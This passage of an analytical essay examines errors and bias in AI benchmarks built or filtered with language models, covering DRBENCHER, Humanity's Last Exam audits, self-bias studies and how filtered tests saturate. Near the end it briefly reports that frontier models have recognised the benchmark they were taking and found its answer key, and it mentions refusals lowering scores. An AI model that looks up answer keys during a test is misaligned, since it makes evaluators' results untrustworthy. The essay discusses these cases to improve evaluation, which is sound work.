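Most of the stale data came from company filings, whose figures change every quarter. Ambiguous questions had clues that didn't single out one entity. Hallucinated clues often exaggerated a true fact. For instance, Wikidata recorded that a compound was found in an organism, and the generator wrote that the organism produced it. In another question, it invented "twin headlands" to connect two unrelated capes. Misplaced properties belonged to a neighbouring entry in the chain of facts. For example, the Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the generator wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

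Lee and colleagues also report 84% validity "excluding stale data", which counts the 30 questions with stale or wrong data as valid. Many of those answers may have been right when the database last changed, but a model that gives the current value will still be marked wrong.

The paper doesn't report how many valid questions the filter removed, so it's unclear how much of the 24.3% comes from filtering. If the filter removed half of the valid questions, the formula implies that about 14% of the pool was faulty beforehand. If it removed 90%, the figure would be only 3%.

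The annotators often disagreed about which questions were faulty. They agreed on 76.1% of the 159 questions with two available judgments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30, far below the minimum of 0.667 set in Krippendorff's textbook. Alpha was low despite the 76.1% agreement because the annotators judged most questions valid, which makes chance agreement high. Two people who each rejected 22% of the questions at random would agree on about 66% of them.

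The agreement figures for the five subjects imply that both annotators rejected roughly 19 of the 159 questions and that only one of them rejected another 38. The faulty share is about 12% if a question counts as faulty only when both reject it, and about 36% if one rejection is enough. The first author therefore had to decide many close cases, and recorded a reason for each verdict. An adjudicator who had not helped to build the benchmark would have made the count more convincing.

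Most of the disagreements (33 of 38) involved judgments about hallucination or ambiguity. Only four concerned stale data, so the count of 30 questions with stale data is probably the most reliable in the table.

### The highest score a perfect model can get

If Lee and colleagues had published all 354 questions without review, a model that answered every valid question correctly and matched none of the faulty gold answers would have scored 268 out of 354, or 75.7%. A model scoring 74% would appear to have 26 points of headroom when it had less than two.

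Faulty questions lower other scores in proportion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% on the 268 valid questions, and would score 15.2% on the full set if it matched none of the faulty answers. Under the same assumption, a ten-point lead between two models would shrink to 7.6 points. A score above the cap would be suspicious, since a model at 85% would have to match at least 38% of the faulty gold answers. It might be using the same outdated database as the builders, or its training data might have included the answer key.

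The cap is approximate because some faulty questions are still answerable. A solver can often identify the Nufenen Pass from the other clues and ignore the false one. If a perfect model got the gold answer on all 23 questions with a hallucinated clue or a misplaced property, the cap would rise to 82%.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

People wrote the questions and answers for Humanity's Last Exam, but screening against frontier models concentrates human errors in the same way. If 5% of the roughly 70,000 logged attempts had contained a wrong answer and all of those had passed the screening, about 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed would have been faulty. The real error rate before screening is unknown, but the human reviewers may have had to catch errors on this scale.

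In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that reviewers with graduate degrees reviewed each question one to three times. This narrowed the 13,000 questions to 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and experts approved the 2,500 public questions. But contributors were competing for $500,000 in prizes, and Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

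In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It checked 321 text-only questions with one of its agents and independent experts (Ríos 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

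One question that FutureHouse criticised asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the gold answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, the element is probably a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, the rarest noble gas in nature, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screen.

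Phan and colleagues responded with a review of their own, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the public test. Phan and colleagues consider this normal for difficult expert-level questions. They add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. That rule is close to FutureHouse's method and explains much of the gap between the two reviews. Expert disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if all of the 15.4% were faulty, a perfect model would score about 85%. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

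*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive correction so far. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the question eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision. The team confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and the Alibaba team chose or combined their proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

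Some of the 1,143 revisions only affected the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so this figure doesn't show how many questions had wrong answers. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only questions whose wording or gold answer had changed, and 9.95 points on the whole text-only test. If the gain came only from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the test. The other models' scores imply between 24% and 29%. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong gold answers is probably lower, although faults among the 689 uncertain questions would raise it.

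Before correction, the seven models in the results table matched the original gold answer on 8% to 20% of the changed questions. The assumption that faulty questions never count as solved is therefore only approximately true here. After correction, the models scored 43% to 52% on the same questions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 19.0% to 48.9%.

The seven models did at least as well on the corrected questions as on the unchanged ones, and most did much better. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the corrected questions right, compared with roughly 40% of the unchanged ones. One would expect this if many of the corrected questions had passed the original screen because their original answers were wrong, not because they were hard. But the unchanged group also includes the uncertain questions, and faults in those may lower the models' scores. The corrections may also favour models, since the experts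 saw the models' answers while deciding what was correct.

One correction depends on how the question is interpreted. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors introduce tiny numerical differences between the two runs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, although an engineer could defend the original answer.

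Correcting the test raised the seven models' overall scores by 7.8 to 11.5 points, but none overtook another. The gaps between them did change. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed Qwen3-Max by 5.1 points before the correction and by 1.8 after it.

### What would remove the faulty questions

The most general remedy is to have experts review the surviving questions. Filtering first leaves them less to read, only 145 questions in the example of 1,000. But they need to be very accurate. If they caught 80% of the faulty questions and kept every valid one, 10 of the remaining 105 questions would still be faulty. That is 9.5%, nearly twice the share before filtering.

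Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) built *ARCH-B*, which tests whether models recognise the same building in photographs and drawings. They generated 2,200 questions and kept for review the 1,013 that at most two of four models had answered correctly. The 147 that all four had missed could have been hard, ambiguous or invalid. Reviewers could try each question without seeing which models had been right, and a question entered the test only if two researchers accepted it. They published 354 questions, so if two people judged all 1,013, they made nearly six judgments for every published question. Some of the rejected questions may have been valid, because the researchers also balanced the types of question.

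Expert review also depends on finding people who can determine the correct answer. Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and left many questions in engineering and the humanities uncertain. Keeping only questions whose answers reviewers can verify makes a test more accurate but narrows its coverage.

Lee and colleagues propose three automatic checks for DRBENCHER, each aimed at one of the main causes of error. To catch stale data, a program could rerun the code on current database values. This takes little effort, but the builders would have to repeat it before each evaluation, and it wouldn't correct values that are still wrong in the database. For finance questions, they could avoid some of the repetition by naming the exact filing and date in the question.

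A program could check for ambiguity by searching Wikidata for every entity that fits the clues and rejecting the question if it found more than one. DRBENCHER already has its generator check for ambiguity, but 24 ambiguous questions passed that check, so a database query would be a useful second test. The query would still miss another entity that fits the clues if its data were incomplete. For example, if Wikidata listed no eruption date for a second volcano, a query that included the date would not find that volcano.

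To catch hallucinated clues, a model from another family could compare each clue with the original fact. The generator currently helps to validate its own questions, so it may miss its own exaggerations. A second model would need only a few calls per question, far fewer than the filter's attempts with tools, but models from different developers also share many errors. The checking model should be given the evidence instead of having to solve the question. Otherwise the builders would discard valid questions because the checking model couldn't solve them, and these are the hard questions the filter was meant to keep.

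Human reviewers could use models' confidence to decide which questions to check first, starting with those where several models confidently give the same answer but the gold answer is different. On the changed questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the error in GPT-5.2's stated confidence fell from 63 to 28 after correction, largely because many of its confident answers were right but had been marked wrong.

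If all three automatic checks worked perfectly and the builders discarded every question the checks caught, DRBENCHER would have 13 faulty questions among 281, or 4.6%. If each check caught only half of the faulty questions it targets, the faulty share would be about 16%, and people would still need to review the surviving questions.

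## Does filtering with one model favour or punish its family?

A self-filter affects the generator's family in two opposite ways. Models tend to do well on questions they wrote, because the questions suit their knowledge and style and sometimes share their mistakes. But discarding the questions the generator solves lowers its score, along with the scores of any models that solve the same questions. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger.

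In this invented example, a generator writes 1,000 questions and solves 700 of them. A relative from the same developer and an outsider from another developer would each solve 60% of a neutral set of questions. The generator's questions suit the relative slightly better, so the relative solves 660 of the 1,000.

| | Relative | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before filtering | 660 | 600 |
| Of these, also solved by the generator | 620 | 500 |
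| Solved among the 300 kept questions | 40 | 100 |
| Score after filtering | 13% | 33% |

The relative leads the outsider by 6 percentage points before filtering and trails it by 20 afterwards. If the relative shared only 560 correct answers with the generator, the two would tie on the filtered test, and if it shared fewer, it would win. The result therefore depends on how closely the family members' successes and failures match and on how much they gain from the way the questions are written.

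### What a model gains by writing the test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias, a model's inflated relative score on a benchmark that it generated. They divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, so that easy and hard tests can be compared, and then calculate:

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

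Suppose a model and the reference group both average 60% on a human-written test, which gives the model a relative score of 1.00. If it gets 77% on its own test and the group averages 70%, its relative score there is 1.10 and its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a test of mathematics and a test of language understanding, and all seven took every test. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models had apparently seen the human-written tests during training, which inflates their relative scores on those tests and hides their self-bias. This makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it can't change the averages, because the seven models were the reference group and their relative scores on any one test therefore always average exactly 1.

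Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by letting each model supply only one part of a test.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answers | Human-written questions with the model's own gold answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by OpenAI's o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

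Wrong gold answers made up 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that records a wrong answer as gold will often make the same mistake when tested and be marked correct. The percentages are rough, because the three mathematics figures add up to 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103.

A self-filter would remove most of this advantage, because it discards the questions on which the generator repeats its own mistake. DRBENCHER doesn't have this problem, since its gold answers come from a program. The remaining sources of advantage are topics and style, each of which raised a model's score in these experiments by about 2% of the group average in mathematics and less than 1% in language understanding. Both effects are small compared with the 20-point loss in the example above, although that loss is invented and the real one could be much smaller.

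The remedy in *SILENCER* is to use several generators. The models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and look at each other's answers before settling the gold answers. The separate tests then go into one mixture, which gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the mixture as a whole. In mathematics, the changes to individual questions lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the tests equally lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it to 0.014. (The starting figure differs from 0.103 because this experiment used a larger reference group and random selections of generators.)

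Much of the improvement comes from dilution. If three models each write a third of the test, each has its advantage on only a third of the questions. In a separate comparison, an equal mixture of three generators left a self-bias of 0.031. With seven generators it was 0.008. Dilution helps less when one family supplies several generators, because each member may gain from the others' questions too. Three of the seven models here derive from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the averages don't show whether they benefited from each other's tests.

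### Self-bias in translation and in judging

Self-bias also appears in a translation task that has no gold answers, so wrong gold answers can't explain it there. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated them. When each model scored the translations of the texts it had written, it ranked itself first on average.

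The study measures self-bias by comparing the rank a model gives itself with the average rank the other two give it. Claude ranked itself 0.55 places higher than its rivals did, GPT-4.1 0.29 and Gemini 0.26. When an independent scoring program rated the translations instead, each model could influence the results only through the texts it had written, and the advantage fell to 0.09 for Claude, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Gemini. Claude's self-bias therefore came mostly from judging, while GPT-4.1's came mostly from writing the texts. A benchmark with fixed gold answers has no model judge, so only the second set of figures is relevant to it.

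Xu and colleagues trace the writing advantage to repetitive texts. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same phrases, and the model that wrote such a text translated it better than the other models did. Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish, possibly because models can write more varied Kurdish. In widely used languages, all three models translate almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure. The result is therefore weak evidence about factual questions in English, such as those in DRBENCHER.

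They also found that a model wrote texts that were easier to translate when it had to supply its own translation with each one. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A generator that has to answer its own questions seems to stay within its abilities. A self-filter pushes in the opposite direction, because it discards whatever the generator can answer.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generator's advantage extends to other models in its family. The benchmark measures how well models judge pairs of conversations about the same document, where one conversation has a deliberate flaw in a single turn. A judge must pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the published set, and ranked second of 21 judges on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set by the same procedure, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh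 and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

The other 19 judges hardly changed rank. Their rank correlation between the two sets was 0.979, which implies that none of them shifted by more than four places. They included GPT-5.4 and two smaller Claude models, so the advantage seems to have belonged to the generator, not its family. The second set had only 107 scored pairs, against 652 in the published one, so its margins of error are about two and a half times as wide. Luck may therefore have exaggerated the two large shifts, but both were in the direction expected from self-bias. RankJudge has no self-filter, so these shifts reflect only the effect of writing the test.

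### A benchmark with both effects

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes *ATAD*, a benchmark of reasoning about text. A "teacher" writes a short problem, such as a paragraph with one sentence that doesn't belong. An "orchestrator" checks that the problem is sound, and a "student" tries to solve it. The problem enters the benchmark if the student fails; otherwise, the teacher writes a harder version. In the main experiments, the same model played all three roles. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA-3.3-70B each produced 700 problems this way, and twelve models from the four families took all four tests.

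This filter is looser than DRBENCHER's. The student makes one attempt per problem, and if the teacher can't produce a valid harder version, the benchmark keeps the last valid one, which the student has usually solved. GPT-4o still scored 72% on its own finished test.

Yoa and colleagues report no family advantage. Their bias index is the average accuracy of the generator's family on its own test minus the average accuracy of all the other models, and three of the four values they report are close to zero. But applying this formula to their published accuracies gives very different values. The last column below shows the same difference averaged over the tests that the other three families generated.

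| Generator | Reported index | Index from the published accuracies | Family's average on the other three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | +13.9 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.2 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.0 | −9.1 | −6.1 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −0.6 | +4.3 | −3.0 |

Even when calculated correctly, the index is a poor measure of bias, because it mostly depends on which families contain weak models. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged under 20% across the four tests, which lowers the Claude family's figure on every test. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. On their own family's test, GPT models scored about 6 points higher than usual and LLaMA models about 7 points higher, while Gemini models scored about 2 points lower and Claude models about 3 points lower. The published data therefore show no consistent advantage or penalty, but they don't show that the bias is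 near zero.

The LLaMA result is what one would expect if both effects were present. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small relative of the generator, scored about 14 points below the twelve-model average on the other families' tests but 1 point above it on LLaMA's own. The generator, LLaMA-3.3-70B, was 9 points above the average on the others' tests and 6 above it on LLaMA's own. The relative may have gained from the familiar questions, while the filter may have reduced the generator's lead. But this could easily have another cause, since there is only one relative.

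Comparing scores from before and after the student's attempts separates the two effects better. On the problems as first written, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B each came first on their own test. On the finished versions, GPT-4o tied for second, three questions out of 700 behind the leader, and LLaMA-3.3-70B came fourth, 44 questions behind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed second on its own test and Gemini 2.0 Flash fifth on its own. No generator gained a place, so the filter probably did some harm to the models it used, but two falls among four generators is weak evidence.

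### Eighteen filter models on the same questions

Phang and colleagues ran the first experiment on the filter's effect, using human-written questions so that no model had an advantage from having written them. They took four existing datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They filtered each dataset with 18 models in turn, from small versions of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, a later and stronger language model, and scored all 18 on the questions that remained.

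The filter is a version of AFLite, the algorithm behind *WinoGrande*, but its classifiers were trained only on separate training questions. In most cases it discarded more than half the test questions in the first round. The scored models had the same starting points as the filter models but were trained separately for the task, so a model wasn't simply retested on the questions it had just failed.

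The ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter model, even when Phang and colleagues excluded each model's result on the set it had filtered. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones. On the sentence tests, strong filters mixed up the order, partly because they left the scores so close together.

To isolate the penalty, each model's rank on the full test was compared with its rank on the version filtered by its own base model. All but the weakest models fell, typically by several places, and none rose. Models in first or last place could move in only one direction, so the evidence comes from those in between. Random changes would have moved some of these up and others down. Since none rose, the result is good evidence that a filter penalises its own model more than it penalises the others.

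This comparison covers only the filter model. It doesn't measure, for instance, how far BERT-Large's score falls when BERT-Base does the filtering. The argument that filtering penalises the whole family depends on related models failing the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* identifies a shared developer as one cause of matching errors, but also found that accurate models from different developers make many of the same errors. Filtering with a strong model may therefore penalise its strongest competitors as well as its relatives.

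Models very different from the filter model may benefit from the filtering. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter models became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter keeps the questions on which those shortcuts fail, while a strong filter solves and removes many of those questions.

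The stronger filters also kept questions on which people disagreed. Five crowdworkers had labelled each item in the two sentence-pair datasets, and at least three had to agree on the gold answer. Agreement was very high among the questions removed in the first round, and became lower among those that remained as the filter models became stronger. The questions people disagreed on could be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. If a family of models tends towards the minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, a filter from that family will keep the question, and the whole family will lose marks for an answer that some crowdworkers also gave.

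The same pattern appears when people write questions to defeat a particular model. Crowdworkers wrote the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI* against RoBERTa-Large. When Phang and colleagues trained models on older data and tested them on these rounds, most scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Because the researchers had only a few such datasets, they treat this result as a sign of a penalty, not proof.

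OpenAI released FrontierScience, a test of expert-level science, in December 2025. Scientists and former olympiad contestants wrote the questions, and OpenAI discarded those that its internal models answered correctly. It said this probably biased the test somewhat against those models. GPT-5.2 still led at launch, with 25% on the research tasks and 77% on the olympiad questions, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. This lead doesn't rule out a penalty, since GPT-5.2 might have led by more on unfiltered questions. It may also have been able to solve many questions that the filtering models had failed.

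### AutoBencher's checks for bias

AutoBencher doesn't filter individual questions, so any penalty to a model family would have to come from its choice of topics. Its design might help the GPT family, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, and might hurt the three models whose failures guided the search for topics.

When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator, the GPT and Claude families kept their order. This is evidence against a large advantage from writing the questions, which would have favoured the Claude models in the new version. However, the comparison covered only one subject, economics, and the gaps between models can change even when their order doesn't.

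The questions that crowdworkers wrote on AutoBencher's topics could provide a cleaner test, because the generator didn't influence their wording. They were about half as difficult as the generator's questions, but difficulty depends only on the best model's score, so this doesn't show whether the GPT models did worse relative to other models. Comparing each family's scores on the two sets of questions would show that.

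The evidence about the models that guided the search is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of them, yet it rose in the ranking on the topic of secret societies. In the safety tests, the Llama models took no part in the search and did unusually well. A search for requests that other models fail to refuse would naturally produce this result, but the Llama models may also refuse more harmful requests than the others. Including them in the search would help to tell these explanations apart.

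### Changing the filter model in DRBENCHER

Lee and colleagues reran DRBENCHER's filter on the same generated questions, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in place of gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss filter had kept 113 questions, and the Llama filter kept 193.

| | Kept by the Llama filter | Removed by the Llama filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the gpt-oss filter | 89 | 24 | 113 |
| Removed by the gpt-oss filter | 104 | unreported | unreported |

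They emphasise that 79% of the questions kept by gpt-oss also survived the Llama filter, and conclude that the choice of filter model only sets how hard the test is. But the 89 shared questions are only 46% of the 193 that the Llama filter kept. If they had built the benchmark with Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b could have solved more than half of the questions.

If the two filters differed only in strictness, the stricter one would, apart from chance, keep only questions that the other also keeps. The 24 questions that Llama solved and gpt-oss failed are exceptions, though some are probably due to chance, because the filter is unreliable for questions that a model solves about half the time. Running the gpt-oss filter twice on the same questions would show how many disagreements to expect from chance. The number of questions before filtering is missing, and without it readers can't tell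 how far an overlap of 89 exceeds what two unrelated filters would produce.

Even complete data on the overlap wouldn't show whether the filter treats model families differently, because that depends on other models' scores. The final results contain one hint. GPT-5.2, which comes from OpenAI like gpt-oss-120b, scored well below Llama 4 Maverick (10.6% against 17.9%). It named the right entity more often, so it must have fallen behind on the figures and calculations. A family penalty would produce this pattern, but nobody has tested that explanation. Qwen3-30B and Mistral Small 3.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 even though they have no connection to OpenAI. The limit on response length may also have affected some models more than others.

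Lee and colleagues could test for a penalty by scoring GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which served as a filter model, on both of their existing sets of 113 and 193 questions. If sharing a developer with the filter model hurts GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.2 should do worse relative to Claude on the set that gpt-oss-120b filtered than on the other set. With so few questions, each score would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so only a large penalty would be detectable.

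The comparison would still not measure any advantage a family gains when its own model writes the questions, because gpt-oss-120b wrote both sets. To measure that, the researchers would need Llama 4 Maverick to write a second set of questions from the same database entries, and each model to filter both writers' questions separately. Scores on the unfiltered questions would show how much each family gains from the writing, and scores on the four filtered versions would show how much of that gain the filter removes.

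## Do filtered tests still measure stronger, later models?

A filter makes a test hard for one model, but most models that take it later are stronger. Whether the test can still rank them depends on how far its questions exceed the filter model's ability.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item-response models, which exam designers use to analyse results, place test-takers and questions on a single scale. In the simplest version:

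chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker has a 50% chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose the filter model has an ability of 0 and every remaining question has a difficulty of 1. On fresh attempts, the filter model solves 27% of the questions, a model two units stronger solves 73%, and a model four units stronger solves 95%. The last column of the table gives the scores on a mixed test with equal numbers of questions at difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

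| Ability | All questions at difficulty 1 | Difficulties from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter model) | 27% | 19% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |
| 6 | 99% | 96% |

The first test separates models best when their abilities are close to 1. Two models with abilities of 0.75 and 1.25 would score 44% and 56%, and with 300 questions that gap is about three times its standard error. Two models with abilities of 4 and 4.5 are just as far apart, but they would score 95.3% and 97.1%, and that gap is only 1.2 times its standard error. The builders would need about 2,100 questions to separate the second pair as clearly as the first.

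A mixed test remains useful for longer as models improve. Scores on it still rise by 15 points between abilities 4 and 6, compared with 4 points on the first test. But it separates early models less well, with scores rising by 31 points between abilities 0 and 2 instead of 46.

Builders who use a self-filter can't easily tell which kind of test they have. The filter model would fail all ten attempts 62% of the time on a question of difficulty 3, and 98% of the time on one of difficulty 6, so ten failures are weak evidence of which difficulty a question has. Yet a later model with an ability of 4 would solve the first question 73% of the time and the second only 12% of the time. Builders could distinguish the two questions by having a stronger model attempt them, but those who filter with the strongest model available don't have one.

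The formula assumes that success on every question depends on the same ability. Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, fitted a slightly more complex version to 29 models' answers to the text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One general factor dominated, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers, so a single scale is a reasonable approximation for these questions.

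Matteson also found that the questions measured ability much less precisely above zero on the scale, where the strongest models score. The best models still got about 40% of the whole exam wrong at the time, and the simple formula predicts good separation at that level. The multiple-choice questions may be easier than the rest, or many of the unsolved questions may be faulty, in which case more ability doesn't help. Either way, a test can stop separating the best models well before their scores approach 100%.

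### OfficeQA Pro after one generation of models

*OfficeQA Pro* draws its questions from nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins and used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 for both of its filters. The closed-book filter left 246 questions, and the filter that gave agents the documents left 133. By March 2026, when the results were published, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some questions from memory that the earlier models could not.

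The closed-book filter was already slightly out of date. Without documents or tools, every model the builders tested got at most three of the 133 questions (under 3%) exactly right. The models came within 5% of the correct figure on 17% to 24% of the questions. DRBENCHER's filter would count those answers as correct, so a closed-book filter with the same tolerance would probably have removed many more questions.

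The second filter lost more of its effect. It discarded a question only if both agents solved it, so the two agents cannot have averaged more than 50% on the remaining questions in the attempts used for filtering. With the same kind of machine-readable documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 56.4%. The newer pair averaged at least five points more, and probably much more, because the older agents would have reached 50% only if they never both failed the same question. The builders also updated the agents' software and revised some questions, so the newer models may not account for the whole gain.

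### Three tests since their launch

People wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SimpleQA, but each project screened them against named models. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions. All three are old enough to show how long such screening keeps a test hard.

| Test | Released | Filter models | Rule for keeping a question |
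|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Late 2024 | Mostly versions of GPT-4 | At least one of four responses is wrong |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and others | All models fail; on multiple choice, they do worse on average than guessing |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | ChatGPT with and without browsing, an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent | All models fail |

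#### Humanity's Last Exam

On the finished exam, the four filter models named in the table scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard was still 46.4% on 1 May 2026, but developers soon reported higher scores. The first four rows below come from company figures collected by R&D World (2026), and the last two come from a comparison by the software company Vellum.

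| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Claude Fable 5.1 preceded the model that Anthropic launched on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It had no tools, so it couldn't have looked up answers to reach its score of 60.9%. Some of that score could come from memorised answers, since the 2,500 questions are public and may have entered the training data. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect this. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, memorisation would be the likely reason.

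With tools, a model can also find the answers online. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a blocklist kept the model away from sources known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then checked every transcript for signs that the model had retrieved an answer from such a source, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. These safeguards make the 64.7% more credible, although a blocklist can miss some pages.

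Scores with tools barely changed from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, while scores without tools rose by about four points. On 2,500 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about one point, so the three highest scores with tools are indistinguishable. They may be approaching the highest score possible given the faulty questions, or searching and calculating may not help with the remaining questions.

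A model's safeguards can also affect its score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in an outside test by the company Artificial Analysis and refused 9% of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong, the model solved about 58% of the questions it answered, close to Anthropic's own figure of 57.8%.

#### BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how the benchmark's builders confirmed that the filter models could not solve them. The test lost its difficulty unusually fast. At launch, OpenAI reported that the finished version of Deep Research already answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, although an early version had served as a filter model.

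By June 2026, R&D World listed four models scoring between 84.3% and 88.0% as single agents or without a stated team. With teams of agents, Claude Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 84.3% to 88.5%, so Opus 4.8 with a team did about as well as the newer Mythos 5 alone. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* later reported 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 in "agentic search", probably the same test. With scores this high, comparisons between models depend heavily on how many agents each developer used.

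Every BrowseComp score involves the web, so researchers can't separate leaked answers from honest searching by removing the tools. Lee and colleagues note that frontier models have identified the benchmark they were taking and found its answer key. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stronger defence than a fixed blocklist. For their own search questions, Beam's developers blocked known datasets, papers and blogs that contain answers, as well as any page whose text closely matched both the question and its answer. The second rule can catch unlisted copies, but not a page that gives the answer without repeating the question.

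#### SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) screened the SimpleQA questions against GPT-4's responses and hoped that the test would stay relevant for the next few generations of models. Scores started higher because their rule was much looser than the other two: a question could stay even if three of the four responses were right. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of false statements by models, reports SimpleQA scores below 40% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but doesn't separate the effect of the screening from the difficulty of the facts.

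In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA from memory. A month later, it reported 90% for a version of GPT-4o with web search, about 50 points more than GPT-4o scored from memory. Tools add far less on Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are harder to look up. Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, whereas contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to write questions that a simple search would not answer. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also audited questions that models solved only with search and removed the easily searchable ones in April 2025.

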